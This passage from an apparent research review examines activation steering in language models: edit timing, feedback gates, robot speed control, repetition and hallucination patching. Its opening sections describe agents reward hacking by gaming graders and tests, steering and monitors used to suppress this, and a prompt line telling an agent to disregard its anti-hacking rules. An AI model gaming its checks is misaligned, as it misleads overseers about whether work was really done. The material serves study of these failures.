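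A similar gap appeared outside coding. On prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday requests that state an exploitable grading rule, the model hacked 42% of the time without steering. With newly optimised vectors, a constant shift at strength 24 reduced this to 12% (interval 10–16%), and capping at −25 reduced it to 18% (15–22%). The constant shift also produced slightly fewer broken answers (6% against 8%). This comparison covers only one strength and one threshold, and other settings gave different trade-offs between hacking and broken answers.

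The widest gap involved a floor, which sets a minimum activation rather than the maximum set by a cap. Meek and colleagues gave the agent written rules against reward hacking and extracted a direction from the sentences in which it cited them. Adding this direction at strength 8 left a hack rate of 3% (1–10%), while a floor at 10 left 20% (13–30%), though the two settings are not equal doses. Putting the rules in the prompt without steering cut hacking to 2%, as low as most of the steering did, but adding a sentence that told the agent to disregard such rules undid most of the benefit.

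### How much each edit disturbs the model

The main argument for capping is that it should disturb the model less, since it skips tokens that look normal. Meek and colleagues measured the disturbance at token t as

size_t = |c_t|·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

where c_t is the distance that the edit moves the activation and Σ is the covariance of unsteered reasoning activations. They then averaged over all tokens, counting the untouched ones as zero. The square root makes a push count for more in directions where activations normally vary little. For the covariance matrix in the earlier toy example, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), a push of length one along the classifier's direction has a size of 1.46, and the same push along the mean difference has a size of 1.

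When a cap and a constant shift use the same u, the square root is the same for both, so only the average distance matters. That distance is |s| for the constant shift, while for the cap it depends on how many tokens exceed the threshold and by how much. The following figures assume bell-shaped projections with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the thresholds are not in the experiment's units.

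| Threshold | Tokens altered | Average lowering | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| −1 | 84% | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 98% | 2.01 | 0.08 |

A high cap really is a light touch. A low cap alters nearly every token, and most of what it does is shift the whole curve down. For a token above the threshold, with m as the average projection, the lowering splits into two parts:

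p_t − τ = (m − τ) + (p_t − m)

The first part is the same for every token, so it is a constant shift. The second removes each token's own fluctuation. As the threshold falls, capping therefore becomes a constant shift plus a flattening of the curve. In the experiment, hacking disappeared only at the two lowest thresholds. This could be because capping removed more peaks or because it lowered the average further.

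### Whether the peaks cause the hacking

Adding a constant shifts the curve without removing its fluctuations, and at −6 it still eliminated hacking in all 60 runs. Stopping the hacking therefore required neither flattening the curve nor knowing when the spikes came, because the shift applied equally to quiet and volatile tokens.

As in the second toy model, the constant shift may still have worked through the trajectory, here by lowering the peaks below whatever level a hack requires. Capping the peaks, an edit suggested by the time course, also worked, as did the cruder constant shift, which ignored the time course. The results therefore don't show that acting on the trajectory fails.

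To find out whether volatility itself contributes, an experimenter would have to change it while holding the average fixed:

p_t → m + k·(p_t − m)

With k = 0.5, the fluctuations around the mean halve, and with k = 2 they double, while the mean stays the same. If hacking fell at k = 0.5 and rose at k = 2, that would be good evidence that the dynamics matter. None of the settings tested this. The nearest comparison is still Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test on conflicting instructions, where holding the projection at a fixed target worked about as well as adding a constant vector, but that test examined a different behaviour in a smaller model.

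The coding experiment also had no control using a random direction of matched size, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model at all. A separate test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the effect depended on the sign of the steering. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character faces an awkward question, and added u at various strengths. Averaged over six stories, the character lied 33% of the time without steering, 56% at +16 and 27% at −16. The drop at −16 was small, and in one story, about a job applicant with an inflated résumé, lying rose from 70% to 90% at that strength.

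### Nearness to the next action

Hack and decline segments both tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, just before the agent acts. A curve that changes before a hack may therefore partly reflect that a tool call is coming, whether or not that call is a hack.

To measure this, Meek and colleagues built an "approach-to-action" direction, e. They took the average activation of tokens 20 to 60 positions before the end of a reasoning turn and subtracted the average for tokens more than 200 positions before the end. They excluded turns that contained hack or decline segments. They also matched the two groups of tokens on how far into the turn they came, so that e would track how soon the agent acts instead of how long it has been reasoning. On held-out transcripts, e separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a classifier that used only a token's position in the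 turn.

Activations moved along e before both honest submissions and hacks. The direction e had a cosine of 0.63 with the component shared by hack and decline segments, which fits the idea that this component relates to finishing. Its cosine with u was −0.24, so movement along e alone would lower the projection onto u. Nearness to action therefore doesn't explain why the projection peaks before a hack. The comparison turns in that analysis also ended in tool calls, which is further reason to think the peaks carry information about hacking in particular.

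Steering against u may work partly by making the agent finish sooner, though. A shift of −6 along u also moves the activation 6 × 0.24 = 1.4 units along e, towards ending the turn. An agent that submits what it has sooner gets fewer opportunities to devise a hack. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that steering against u makes the agent more inclined both to reject hacking and to finish. Either effect would produce the rise in honest submissions, from 60% to 88% at a shift of −4. The optimised vector has the same ambiguity, since all six sentences it is trained to promote mention submitting.

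The stable solve rates are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the steered agent gives up early on everything. A direct test would steer with the part of u that is perpendicular to e. This part is long enough to steer with, since it keeps √(1 − 0.24²), or 97%, of u's length. Meek and colleagues used it to plot trajectories but not to steer.

### Other signals of reward hacking

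Spikes before a hack are not universal. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, then used a classifier on their activations to score each token of their reasoning. In Llama, the score started high and declined. In Qwen, it climbed towards the end, and in Falcon the pattern depended on how much of the training data contained hacks. An edit aimed at late peaks would therefore suit Qwen but not Llama. The scores may partly reflect the fine-tuning itself, because the classifier learned to distinguish a hack-trained model from a benign one.

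Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied these scores to agents playing a text-based household game with added opportunities to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. The scores did not consistently rise late in the run-up to risky actions. A higher average score also did not reliably mean more exploitative actions. A Qwen model trained only on hacking examples had the highest average score, 0.97, but took exploitative actions in 2% of steps. One trained on an even mixture scored 0.89 and took them in 45%.

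Wilhelm and Kao also compared steering at every token with gated steering, which switches on only when a score passes a threshold. Constant steering produced the largest reductions in cheating, and gated steering worked less consistently. They present only a selection of settings, so this evidence is weaker than a full table would be, but it agrees with the results in the coding agent.

In a much larger model, the signal followed the course of the task more closely. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted from stories about desperate characters. On a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, the projection onto this direction started low, rose after each failed attempt and spiked when the model's reasoning turned to cheating. It fell once the hack passed the tests. Across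 a set of similar tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and steering with a "calm" vector reduced it.

These experiments show that the level of the projection affects behaviour, but they leave open whether the climb from failure to failure matters beyond the level it reaches. The climb may not reflect a state that accumulates. In the full paper, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity, and they describe the directions as tracking whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. Each failure message could therefore raise the projection afresh, with later tokens attending back to earlier ones.

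All of these edits leave the weights fixed. Capping a predictive direction is much less effective when training continues. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models write access to their own tests during reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring outputs. They extracted a "shortcut" direction from sentences unrelated to coding, and it distinguished hacks from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. Whenever the models generated text in training, Wu and Tang capped the activations' component along this direction at 0. The trained models still hacked in 72% and 53% of test cases, compared with 99.9% and 79% without the cap.

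Using the same direction to reduce the reward for suspicious outputs worked better, and left 25% and 15%. Wu and Tang's explanation is that training can get around a blocked direction. They did not test a constant shift, so we can't tell whether the failure is specific to capping. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works as a penalty during training.

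For models that have already learned to hack, it may be best to intervene before the response begins. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026), steering on prompt tokens gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than steering on response tokens. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking or reduce it. Editing prompt activations can still work through the trajectory that follows, but it doesn't require knowing when that trajectory will spike.

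## Whether the timing of an edit matters

Steering on prompt tokens alone can reduce reward hacking, so an edit doesn't always have to continue while the model writes. Most steering methods nevertheless add the same vector at every token. A more general form lets the strength vary:

h_t ← h_t + c_t·v

Here v is the direction and c_t is the strength at token t. If two edits share the same direction, layer and total strength, any difference between their effects must come from the schedule.

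| Schedule | Strength c_t |
|---|---|
| Constant | c |
| First k tokens only | c while t < k, then 0 |
| Linear decay | c·max(1 − t/K, 0) |
| Exponential decay | c·e^(−t/τ) |
| Power-law decay | c/(1 + ωt)^r |
| Gated | c at selected tokens, otherwise 0 |
| Closed-loop | depends on the gap between a measured value and a target |

The first five are state edits applied on a schedule. A gate may respond to the current activation, as capping does. A closed-loop rule (one that uses feedback) is a dynamics edit if it also responds to earlier values.

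### A few tokens against all of them

Zhu and Zhu call the second schedule prefix steering. They count the last prompt token as t = 0, so k = 1 edits only that token. They tested it on two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and two OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a maths solution with the answer in a box or in plain text. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam or on the maths problems themselves.

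Editing only the first one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of constant steering and reduced accuracy less. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Constant steering had the strongest effect in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried linear decay, exponential decay and two rules that adapt the steering strength to the model's current state. These methods gave more control than the short edits in several settings, but they did not consistently improve both control and accuracy.

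The answer-format tasks are the most informative because the solutions could run to 4,096 tokens, and the edit still affected the final line even though it ended before or just after the reasoning began.

The total strength varies in these comparisons. Over a 512-token response, constant steering at strength c adds up to 512c, exponential decay with τ = 128 to about 126c, and a one-token edit to c. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. They tried only four strengths, each ten times the last, so the best constant strength may have fallen between two of them. On the refusal task they also plotted the results at different strengths, and short prefixes still gave the better trade-off.

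A calculation in the same paper helps explain why one strong edit can replace many weak ones. Suppose a later token pays attention a_i to each steered token i. A single edit at token j has about the same effect on that attention output if

c_one = c_many × (sum of a_i over all steered tokens) / a_j

If constant steering applies a strength of 0.1 to 128 tokens that receive equal attention, a single edit to token j needs a strength of 12.8 to match it. If token j receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, the edit needs a strength of only 1.37. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength matched the attention outputs of constant steering better than the other strengths Zhu and Zhu tried.

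For this attention step, the attention-weighted total matters, not when the edits occurred. But the formula assumes that the text, the earlier activations and the attention weights stay the same, and in free generation they don't. Edits that match constant steering may also reproduce its damage.

### Decay and the first word

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, made two Gemma-2 models solve maths problems step by step using an edit whose strength decayed as a power law. The edit's direction came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, most of them zero for any given token. At a constant strength of 600, the smaller model got stuck repeating "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy, but Xie found the decaying edit worked better.

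Xie's decay was steep, with ω = 0.5 and r = 3 or 4. A strength of 400 at the first step falls to 3.2 or 0.64 by t = 8, so between 62% and 76% of the total steering strength is applied at the first step. This makes the schedule close to prefix steering.

The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, suggest how such a brief push works:

| Accuracy on GSM8K, % | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
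|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| Decaying edit | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4 ("Since") | 51.6 ("to") |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

The edit did almost exactly as well as adding one word. It probably worked mainly by changing how the answer began, and the model then continued in line with what it had already written. This explanation is less plausible for Zhu and Zhu's answer formats, since the opening of a solution gives little indication of whether its final answer will be in a box. In that case, later tokens may have kept attending to the edited activation.

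Slower decay (r = 1 or 2) gave lower accuracy. It also applied more steering in total, so Xie's results can't separate the benefit of stopping early from the benefit of steering less.

### Edits that come too late

If the text comes to determine the model's behaviour so quickly, an edit that starts late should have trouble changing that behaviour. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) varied when the edit began in Llama-3.2 3B on four questions. One question asks for the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and concluded that there was a 3% loss.

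Zur and colleagues first measured how committed the model was at each token by sampling alternative continuations and counting their final answers. They then built a steering vector for "3% profit" from 500 runs that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. For each starting token, they added the vector at that token and every later one, and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that reached "3% profit", minus the share expected without steering.

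Steering success was relatively high for starting points up to token 114, the word "loss", and then dropped to nearly zero. The unsteered distribution of answers shifted at the same token. Starting later also leaves fewer tokens to steer, but losing a single token can't explain so sudden a drop. Whether the same vector at the same strength worked depended on what the model had already written.

Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are uncertain, but their evidence for this is weaker than for the sudden drop. Across the tokens of one example, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the unsteered probability of "3% profit" (both on logarithmic scales). This probability is also not a measure of uncertainty. If a model would give an answer 95% of the time without steering, it is nearly certain, and steering towards that answer can add at most five percentage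 points.

Llama's activations partway through its reasoning seem to contain information about its likely final answers that is hard to recover from the text alone. On ten questions, Zur and colleagues trained probes to predict the distribution of those answers. Probes on Llama's own activations had a prediction error of 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 0.19 for probes on the activations of a Gemma model given the same text.

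### Choosing tokens on a fixed budget

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating timing. It fixed the steering direction, layer and strength, as well as the fraction of tokens to steer, so its gates differed only in which tokens they selected. It tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on reducing toxicity and on inducing fear or sadness.

One of their gates steers a token when its projection onto the desired direction falls below a threshold. The other uses feedback. With p_t as the standardised projection and s* as a target level, it computes

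e_t = s* − p_t

ē_t = 0.8·ē_{t−1} + 0.2·e_t

chance of steering token t = b + κ_P·e_t + κ_I·ē_t, limited to the range 0 to 1

The first line is the current shortfall, and the second is a running average over roughly the last five tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues adjusted the constant b so that the gate used the intended budget.

At the smallest budgets, both gates shifted behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. The differences shrank as the budget grew, because at large budgets every gate steers nearly every token. The feedback gate steered about half of the tokens and achieved 89 to 92% of the emotional shift from constant steering.

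The feedback gate also did much less damage. Eshraghi and colleagues measured perplexity on ordinary instructions while applying the toxicity edit to Gemma. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. It was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with constant steering. When half of the tokens were steered, it was 30.2 with tokens selected at random and 23.9 with tokens selected by the feedback gate.

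To find out what the feedback gate gained from its memory, they removed its terms in turn, again steering half of the tokens:

| What determines the chance of steering | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same chance everywhere) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent average shortfall | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current shortfall | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the current value of the projection, which is information about the state. Adding its recent history improved the reduction by another 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each figure. However, Eshraghi and colleagues gave history little weight. They set κ_P = 1 and κ_I = 0.2, so before the limits apply, a shortfall of 1 contributes 1.2 to the chance of steering if it persists and at most 1.02 if it flips sign at every token. A larger κ_I would test the value of history better.

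Part of the two informed gates' advantage could also come from changing the activations more in total, rather than from timing. After each edit, Eshraghi and colleagues limited the projection onto the steering direction to between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, the edit subtracts 35. Ignoring a further correction for the activation's length, a token with a projection of 30 therefore falls by 30, while a token with a projection of 5 falls by only 5. Both gates favour tokens with high toxicity projections, so they change activations more than random selection does, even though they steer the same number of tokens.

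### Edits that vary without a schedule

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, let a trained network compute a different edit for each token. Starting from the current activation, the network moves it in N small steps:

h ← h + (T/N)·f(h, s, concept)

where f is the learned step, s is the time within the edit and T controls the strength. This "time" has nothing to do with the growing text. All N steps occur at one layer, for one token, before the model continues its computation. The curved paths that Jin and colleagues found are therefore paths within a single edit and not activation trajectories in the sense used here.

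The evidence also bears on whether every token should receive the same edit. The edits to different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.294, compared with 1 for a constant vector. On AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steered text expresses a concept, follows instructions and reads fluently, the method scored 1.015 out of 2 for new concepts in Gemma-2 2B. An otherwise similar version with one step scored 0.837, and prompting scored 0.762.

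Comparing one step with three tests how flexible the edit is, since even the one-step version adapts to each token. Jin and colleagues came closer to testing timing when they removed the part of the network that combines information across token positions, which lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.969. As in the gating experiment, earlier tokens helped a little, but most of the benefit remained without them. A direct test of whether variation between tokens matters would replace each response's edits with their average, but they did not report one.

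### Feedback control of robots

Feedback ought to be most useful for behaviours that exist only over time, such as speed. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its main model, OpenVLA, computes each movement from the current observation alone, so it can't calculate the arm's speed in a single pass. Information carries over from one step to the next through the physical scene, much as it does through the text in a language model.

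The constant edit sets ten motion-related neurons to a fixed value. The closed-loop edit recalculates the value at every step from the gap e_t between a target speed and the measured speed:

c_t = K_P·e_t + K_I·(e_0 + … + e_t) + K_D·(e_t − e_{t−1})

Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The first responds to the current gap, the second to the gap accumulated so far and the third to the gap's latest change. Babu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a controller that could set each neuron separately, rewarding it for both speed and completing the task.

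They report that strong constant steering for speed cut task success to 1.8%, while the two controllers kept it at 72.5% and 76.1%. This looks like strong evidence for feedback until we include the speeds. The target was 30 cm/s, and these are averages over four groups of simulated tasks:

| Setting | Speed, cm/s | Task success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.2 | 71.4 |
| Constant, 5 | 14.4 | 71.6 |
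| Constant, 10 | 14.1 | 57.9 |
| Constant, 20 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 72.5 |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1 |

The controllers preserved task success but hardly changed the speed. The weakest constant edit did as well as the PID controller on both measures. Because averages can hide fast movements between pauses, Babu and colleagues also measured how far the speed exceeded 20 cm/s while the arm was moving quickly. Only the strongest constant edit clearly raised this figure.

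The PID settings make the result harder to interpret. With K_P = 4 and a gap of 16 cm/s, the proportional term alone is 64. Babu and colleagues capped the output at 20, so the controller should have acted much like the strongest constant edit, which ruined the tasks. If their code measured speed in metres per second, the same term would be only 0.64, which would explain why there was almost no steering.

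A second benchmark gives better evidence for feedback. Without steering, the arm moved at 16.9 cm/s and succeeded 40% of the time. The learned controller raised the speed to 21.4 cm/s and success to 48.9%, and the PID controller reached 18.9 cm/s and 45.8%. Constant steering at 20 produced the highest speed, 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. Babu and colleagues did not report a weaker constant edit on this benchmark, and one might have matched the controllers. The learned controller's advantage could also come from its training, which rewarded success directly.

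They argue that constant edits are especially unsuitable for behaviours that vary over time, such as speed and smoothness. But they tested only speed and height. Height is defined at any single moment, yet steering for it with the strongest constant edit still reduced success to 27.4%. Strong constant steering for speed did more harm.

### Effects that develop during generation

An edit's effect can also grow or fade after it is applied, whatever the schedule. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, studied this with repetition in Llama-3.1-70B. They generated texts of up to 300 tokens from one prompt at 14 temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is) and measured the fraction of four-word sequences that were repeats.

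They computed a direction as the difference in means between the most and the least repetitive quarter of the texts. Their "hidden coordinate", x_n, is the projection onto this direction at step n. On 140 new texts, the average of x_n had a rank correlation of 0.933 with repetition. Temperature affects both and accounts for some of this correlation, but it was still 0.565 after they subtracted the average at each temperature.

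Pushing the activations along the direction also changed behaviour. At a temperature of 1, the strongest push towards repetition raised the repeated fraction by 0.255 (95% interval 0.097 to 0.433). Johnson and colleagues also pushed along four directions at right angles to it. Across 36 combinations of direction, strength and temperature, the change in repetition had a correlation of 0.842 with the later change in x_n, but only 0.199 with the immediate change.

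To see how an immediate change can be such a poor guide, consider the kind of rule that they propose for the coordinate:

x_{n+1} ≈ a + b·x_n − c·x_n³ + κ·x_{n−1} + noise

With a = 0, b = 1.5, c = 0.5, κ = 0 and no noise, the coordinate settles at either −1, for varied text, or 1, for repetitive text. If it starts at −1, a single push of 0.8 takes it to −0.2, and it returns to −1. A push of 1.2 takes it to 0.2, after which it climbs through 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94 towards 1. A push of 1.8 also ends at 1. The first two pushes have opposite results even though they differ less in size than the last two, which have the same result.

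This example only illustrates how feedback can amplify or erase a push. When Johnson and colleagues fitted such rules to their data, curved versions predicted the next value about as well as a straight line. Including the previous value, x_{n−1}, improved predictions by a median of 4.6%. The fits are therefore evidence of some short-term memory, but not of two stable states.

The contrast between 0.842 and 0.199 also has a simpler explanation. Pushing at right angles to the hidden direction barely changes x_n at the moment of the edit, so for four of the five directions the immediate change could hardly predict anything. The experiment shows that such pushes can still change x_n later, once the altered computation has affected further tokens.

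The repetition may itself cause the later change in x_n. Johnson and colleagues defined the coordinate by comparing repetitive texts with varied ones, so any edit that makes the text repetitive should raise it. To test whether the edit increases repetition through x_n, an experimenter could push along one of the other directions while holding x_n at its unedited values. If repetition still rose, the change in x_n would be a by-product of the change in behaviour, like the ramp in the first toy model.

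All of these were constant edits, applied at every step after the first 16 tokens. Their results support the view that an edit's effect develops during generation, and that researchers should measure it after the model has written for a while. They don't show that changing the edit over time would have worked better.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes the slope, order or volatility of a projection while holding its average fixed, or compares a replayed recording of a trajectory with a constant edit of the same average level. The evidence that timing matters comes from edits that also differ in total strength, the information they use or the text before them.

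The edit described earlier, which forces a projection onto a chosen course, could directly test whether timing matters. An experimenter would record the course q_t from a run that shows the behaviour, then impose it on runs that normally don't show it. Other runs would receive the same values in shuffled order, or their average at every token. For a ramp from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten equal steps, the average is 0.55.

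The recorded, shuffled and flat courses have the same average level, and the recorded and shuffled courses also have the same spread of values. If the recorded course produced the behaviour more often than the shuffled one, the order of the values would matter. If those two produced it equally often, and more often than the flat course, the spread would be enough. If all three had the same effect, the average level would explain the result. The experimenter would also need to check how far each course moved the activations, because the same q_t can require a larger push in one run than in another. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' fixed target resembles the flat course, but they did not test a recorded one.

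## Hallucination: paths that fork at the first token and resist correction

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, compared true and false answers to the same prompt, then copied activations from one kind of answer into the other. Akarlar concludes that a model commits to a hallucination at the first token and that the false path is then hard to correct. The true and false paths do separate early, but the published counts give little support to the claim that false paths are hard to correct.

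### The same prompt, true and false

Akarlar gave 61 short prompts, most of them unfinished sentences, to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. The model wrote 20 continuations of each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and a program labelled each continuation true, false or neither by searching for particular phrases. A prompt counted as bifurcating if at least two of its continuations were labelled true and at least two were labelled false.

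| Type of prompt | Prompts | Bifurcating | Average share false, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a false premise | 14 | 12 | 50 |
| Question about something invented | 22 | 8 | 89 |
| Simple fact | 14 | 4 | 23 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Fact that takes several steps | 4 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the paper's full list of prompts. (Its summary gives 13 bifurcating prompts with false premises, but then the total would be 28 and not 27.)

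One bifurcating prompt was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Three continuations named Naypyidaw, which is correct, and 17 named Yangon. Comparing continuations of the same prompt is a good design because it rules out differences in question difficulty.

Akarlar then measured how far the model's predictions for the next token diverged between the true and the false runs, using six runs of each kind. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

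D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log[P(x)/Q(x)]

P and Q are the average predictions in the false and the true runs, and the sum covers every possible next token x. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in P and (0.1, 0.9) in Q, the divergence is 1.76.

Before the first token, the divergence was necessarily 0 because the prompt was the same. After the model had written one token, the divergence ranged from 0.12 to 19.25. It passed 0.5 at that point in 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, and one token later in the other two, which were arithmetic. The activations separated first in layers 20 to 27 and then in the lower layers, and the gap kept widening.

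Most of this divergence would appear between any two groups of answers that begin differently, even if all of them were true. A model that has just written "Yangon" predicts different words from one that has just written "Naypyidaw". Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the fork, not its mechanism.

The first token doesn't always decide the outcome. For the prompt "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," the paper gives two continuations that begin with "it", one correcting the premise and the other accepting it.

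### Copying activations between runs

To test whether the activations carried the difference, Akarlar patched them in both directions between true and false runs of the same prompt. Correction means copying an activation from a true run into a false run and getting a true answer. Corruption means copying one from a false run into a true run and getting a false answer. Each patch replaced the residual stream at one layer for the latest token, normally the first one the model had written. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer in each direction, three on each of eight bifurcating prompts.

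| Result | Correction, % | Corruption, % |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 33.3 (layer 24) | 87.5 (layer 20) |
| Average of all layers | 16 | 68 |
| Worst layer | 4.2 | 54.2 |
| Patch from a true run of another prompt | 12.5 | no counterpart |
| Patch from another false run of the same prompt | 12.5 | no counterpart |
| New sample without a patch | 10.4 | not reported |

The best correction rate is higher than the rate without a patch (p = 0.025), but the comparison with a true activation from another prompt is borderline (p = 0.056). Neither test accounts for Akarlar picking the best of 28 layers.

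If every layer had the same 16% chance of correcting a run, the best of 28 layers would reach 33.3% or more about 55% of the time. If every layer had a 68% chance of corrupting a run, the best would reach 87.5% about 54% of the time. The differences between layers therefore look like noise, and the averages are a better guide than the peaks. Akarlar calls the choice of best layers exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

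By the time the patch is applied, the differing token is already in the text. A patch at layer 24 changes what later tokens read from that position only in layers 25 to 27. In the first 25 layers, later tokens still attend to keys and values computed from "Yangon". Both routes described earlier, the text and most of the stored attention state, therefore still favour the original answer.

A patch at layer 0 should largely avoid this problem. The two runs differ at only one position, so replacing its activation near the bottom of the network replaces almost everything that distinguishes them. If the first token really committed the model, this patch should turn most false runs into true ones. It corrected 25% and corrupted 66.7%, much like the patches at other layers. Either the first token settles less than Akarlar supposes, or the patch didn't last. (If the program recomputed the earlier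 activations at every step without reapplying the patch, the edit could affect only the choice of the next token.)

### Where the patched runs ended up

Akarlar also reports how many patched runs ended as neither true nor false, so we can work out all three outcomes. There were 672 runs in each direction across the 28 layers:

| Starting run and patch | Ended true | Ended false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
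| False run, true activation | 107 (16%) | 452 (67%) | 113 (17%) |
| True run, false activation | 104 (15%) | 457 (68%) | 111 (17%) |

The two rows are almost identical, so runs that started true were no more likely to end true than runs that started false. The average corruption rate is about four times the average correction rate because false endings were about four times as common as true ones, whichever way the runs started.

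One explanation is that neither the patch nor the original first token had much lasting effect, so each trial was close to a fresh sample from a prompt that usually gets a false answer. The baseline is consistent with this explanation. If 10.4% of fresh samples were true, up to 89.6% could have been false, so even the peak corruption rate of 87.5% might be no higher than the rate without a patch.

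Akarlar instead describes the lowest corruption rate, 54.2%, as five times the 10.4% baseline, but 10.4% is the rate of *true* answers. The full list of prompts gives a better idea of the missing figure, since 55% of ordinary continuations across the 27 bifurcating prompts were false and 32% were true. The eight prompts used for patching may have been harder than average. But even the eight with the fewest true continuations averaged 16% true, so the 10.4% baseline (5 of 48 samples) is probably a little low by chance.

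The attractor account can also explain the table, if any mixture of a true and a false run tends to end false. General damage to the model from patching can explain it too. For many of these prompts, the model has to reject a false premise or say that something doesn't exist to answer truthfully, and an ordinary continuation that does neither counts as false. A patch that merely disrupted the model could therefore produce many "hallucinations" without carrying anything specific to falsehood.

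Two further controls would help to separate these explanations. The first is to patch a true run with an activation from another true run of the same prompt. If nearly all of these runs stayed true, the false activation would be causing the corruption, but if two thirds ended false, the corruption rate would not be evidence of that. The second is to patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt, which would measure the effect of disruption. Akarlar ran the corresponding controls for correction but reports none for corruption.

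### Whether correction needs a longer patch

Akarlar argues that a single patch is enough to corrupt a run but that correcting one takes several consecutive patches. Patching layer 20 for one token corrected 12.5% of false runs, and patching it for four tokens corrected 33.3%. Each condition had only 24 trials, so the difference is between 3 corrections and 8, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

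The same single-token patch also gave different results elsewhere in the paper:

| Analysis of layer 20, first token | Correction, % | Corruption, % |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 20.8 | 87.5 |
| Comparing starting tokens | 29.2 | 58–67 (range over all tokens) |
| Comparing lengths of patch | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| Controls | 33.3 | none |

The 33.3% in the last row probably belongs to layer 24, which had the same figure in the layer comparison. The other three figures still range from 3 to 7 corrections out of 24. If the baseline is 29.2%, patching four tokens instead of one adds only one correction. A one-token patch at layer 24 did as well as the four-token patch at layer 20. Longer patches also raised corruption from 58.3% to 75.0%, so any benefit of patching more tokens wasn't limited to correction.

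Starting the intervention at the third token instead of the first reduced the correction rate from 29.2% to 12.5%, while the corruption rate stayed roughly level. This agrees with the finding by Zur and colleagues that steering can stop working once the model has written a decisive word, but a difference of 7 corrections to 3 is again weak evidence.

### An attractor or just the text

An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby paths approach over time, like −1 and 1 in the earlier example of repetition. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. Akarlar proposes that hallucination has a wide, stable basin and that paths to true answers are easily pushed out of theirs.

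To find the boundary of a basin, an experimenter would apply increasingly large pushes until the path stopped returning. Akarlar's patches all replaced the whole activation, so they can't locate that boundary. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly receive their own output, adds that the loop includes the sampling step and the rule for updating the text as well as the model. A path may therefore persist because the words persist, even without a restoring force in the activations.

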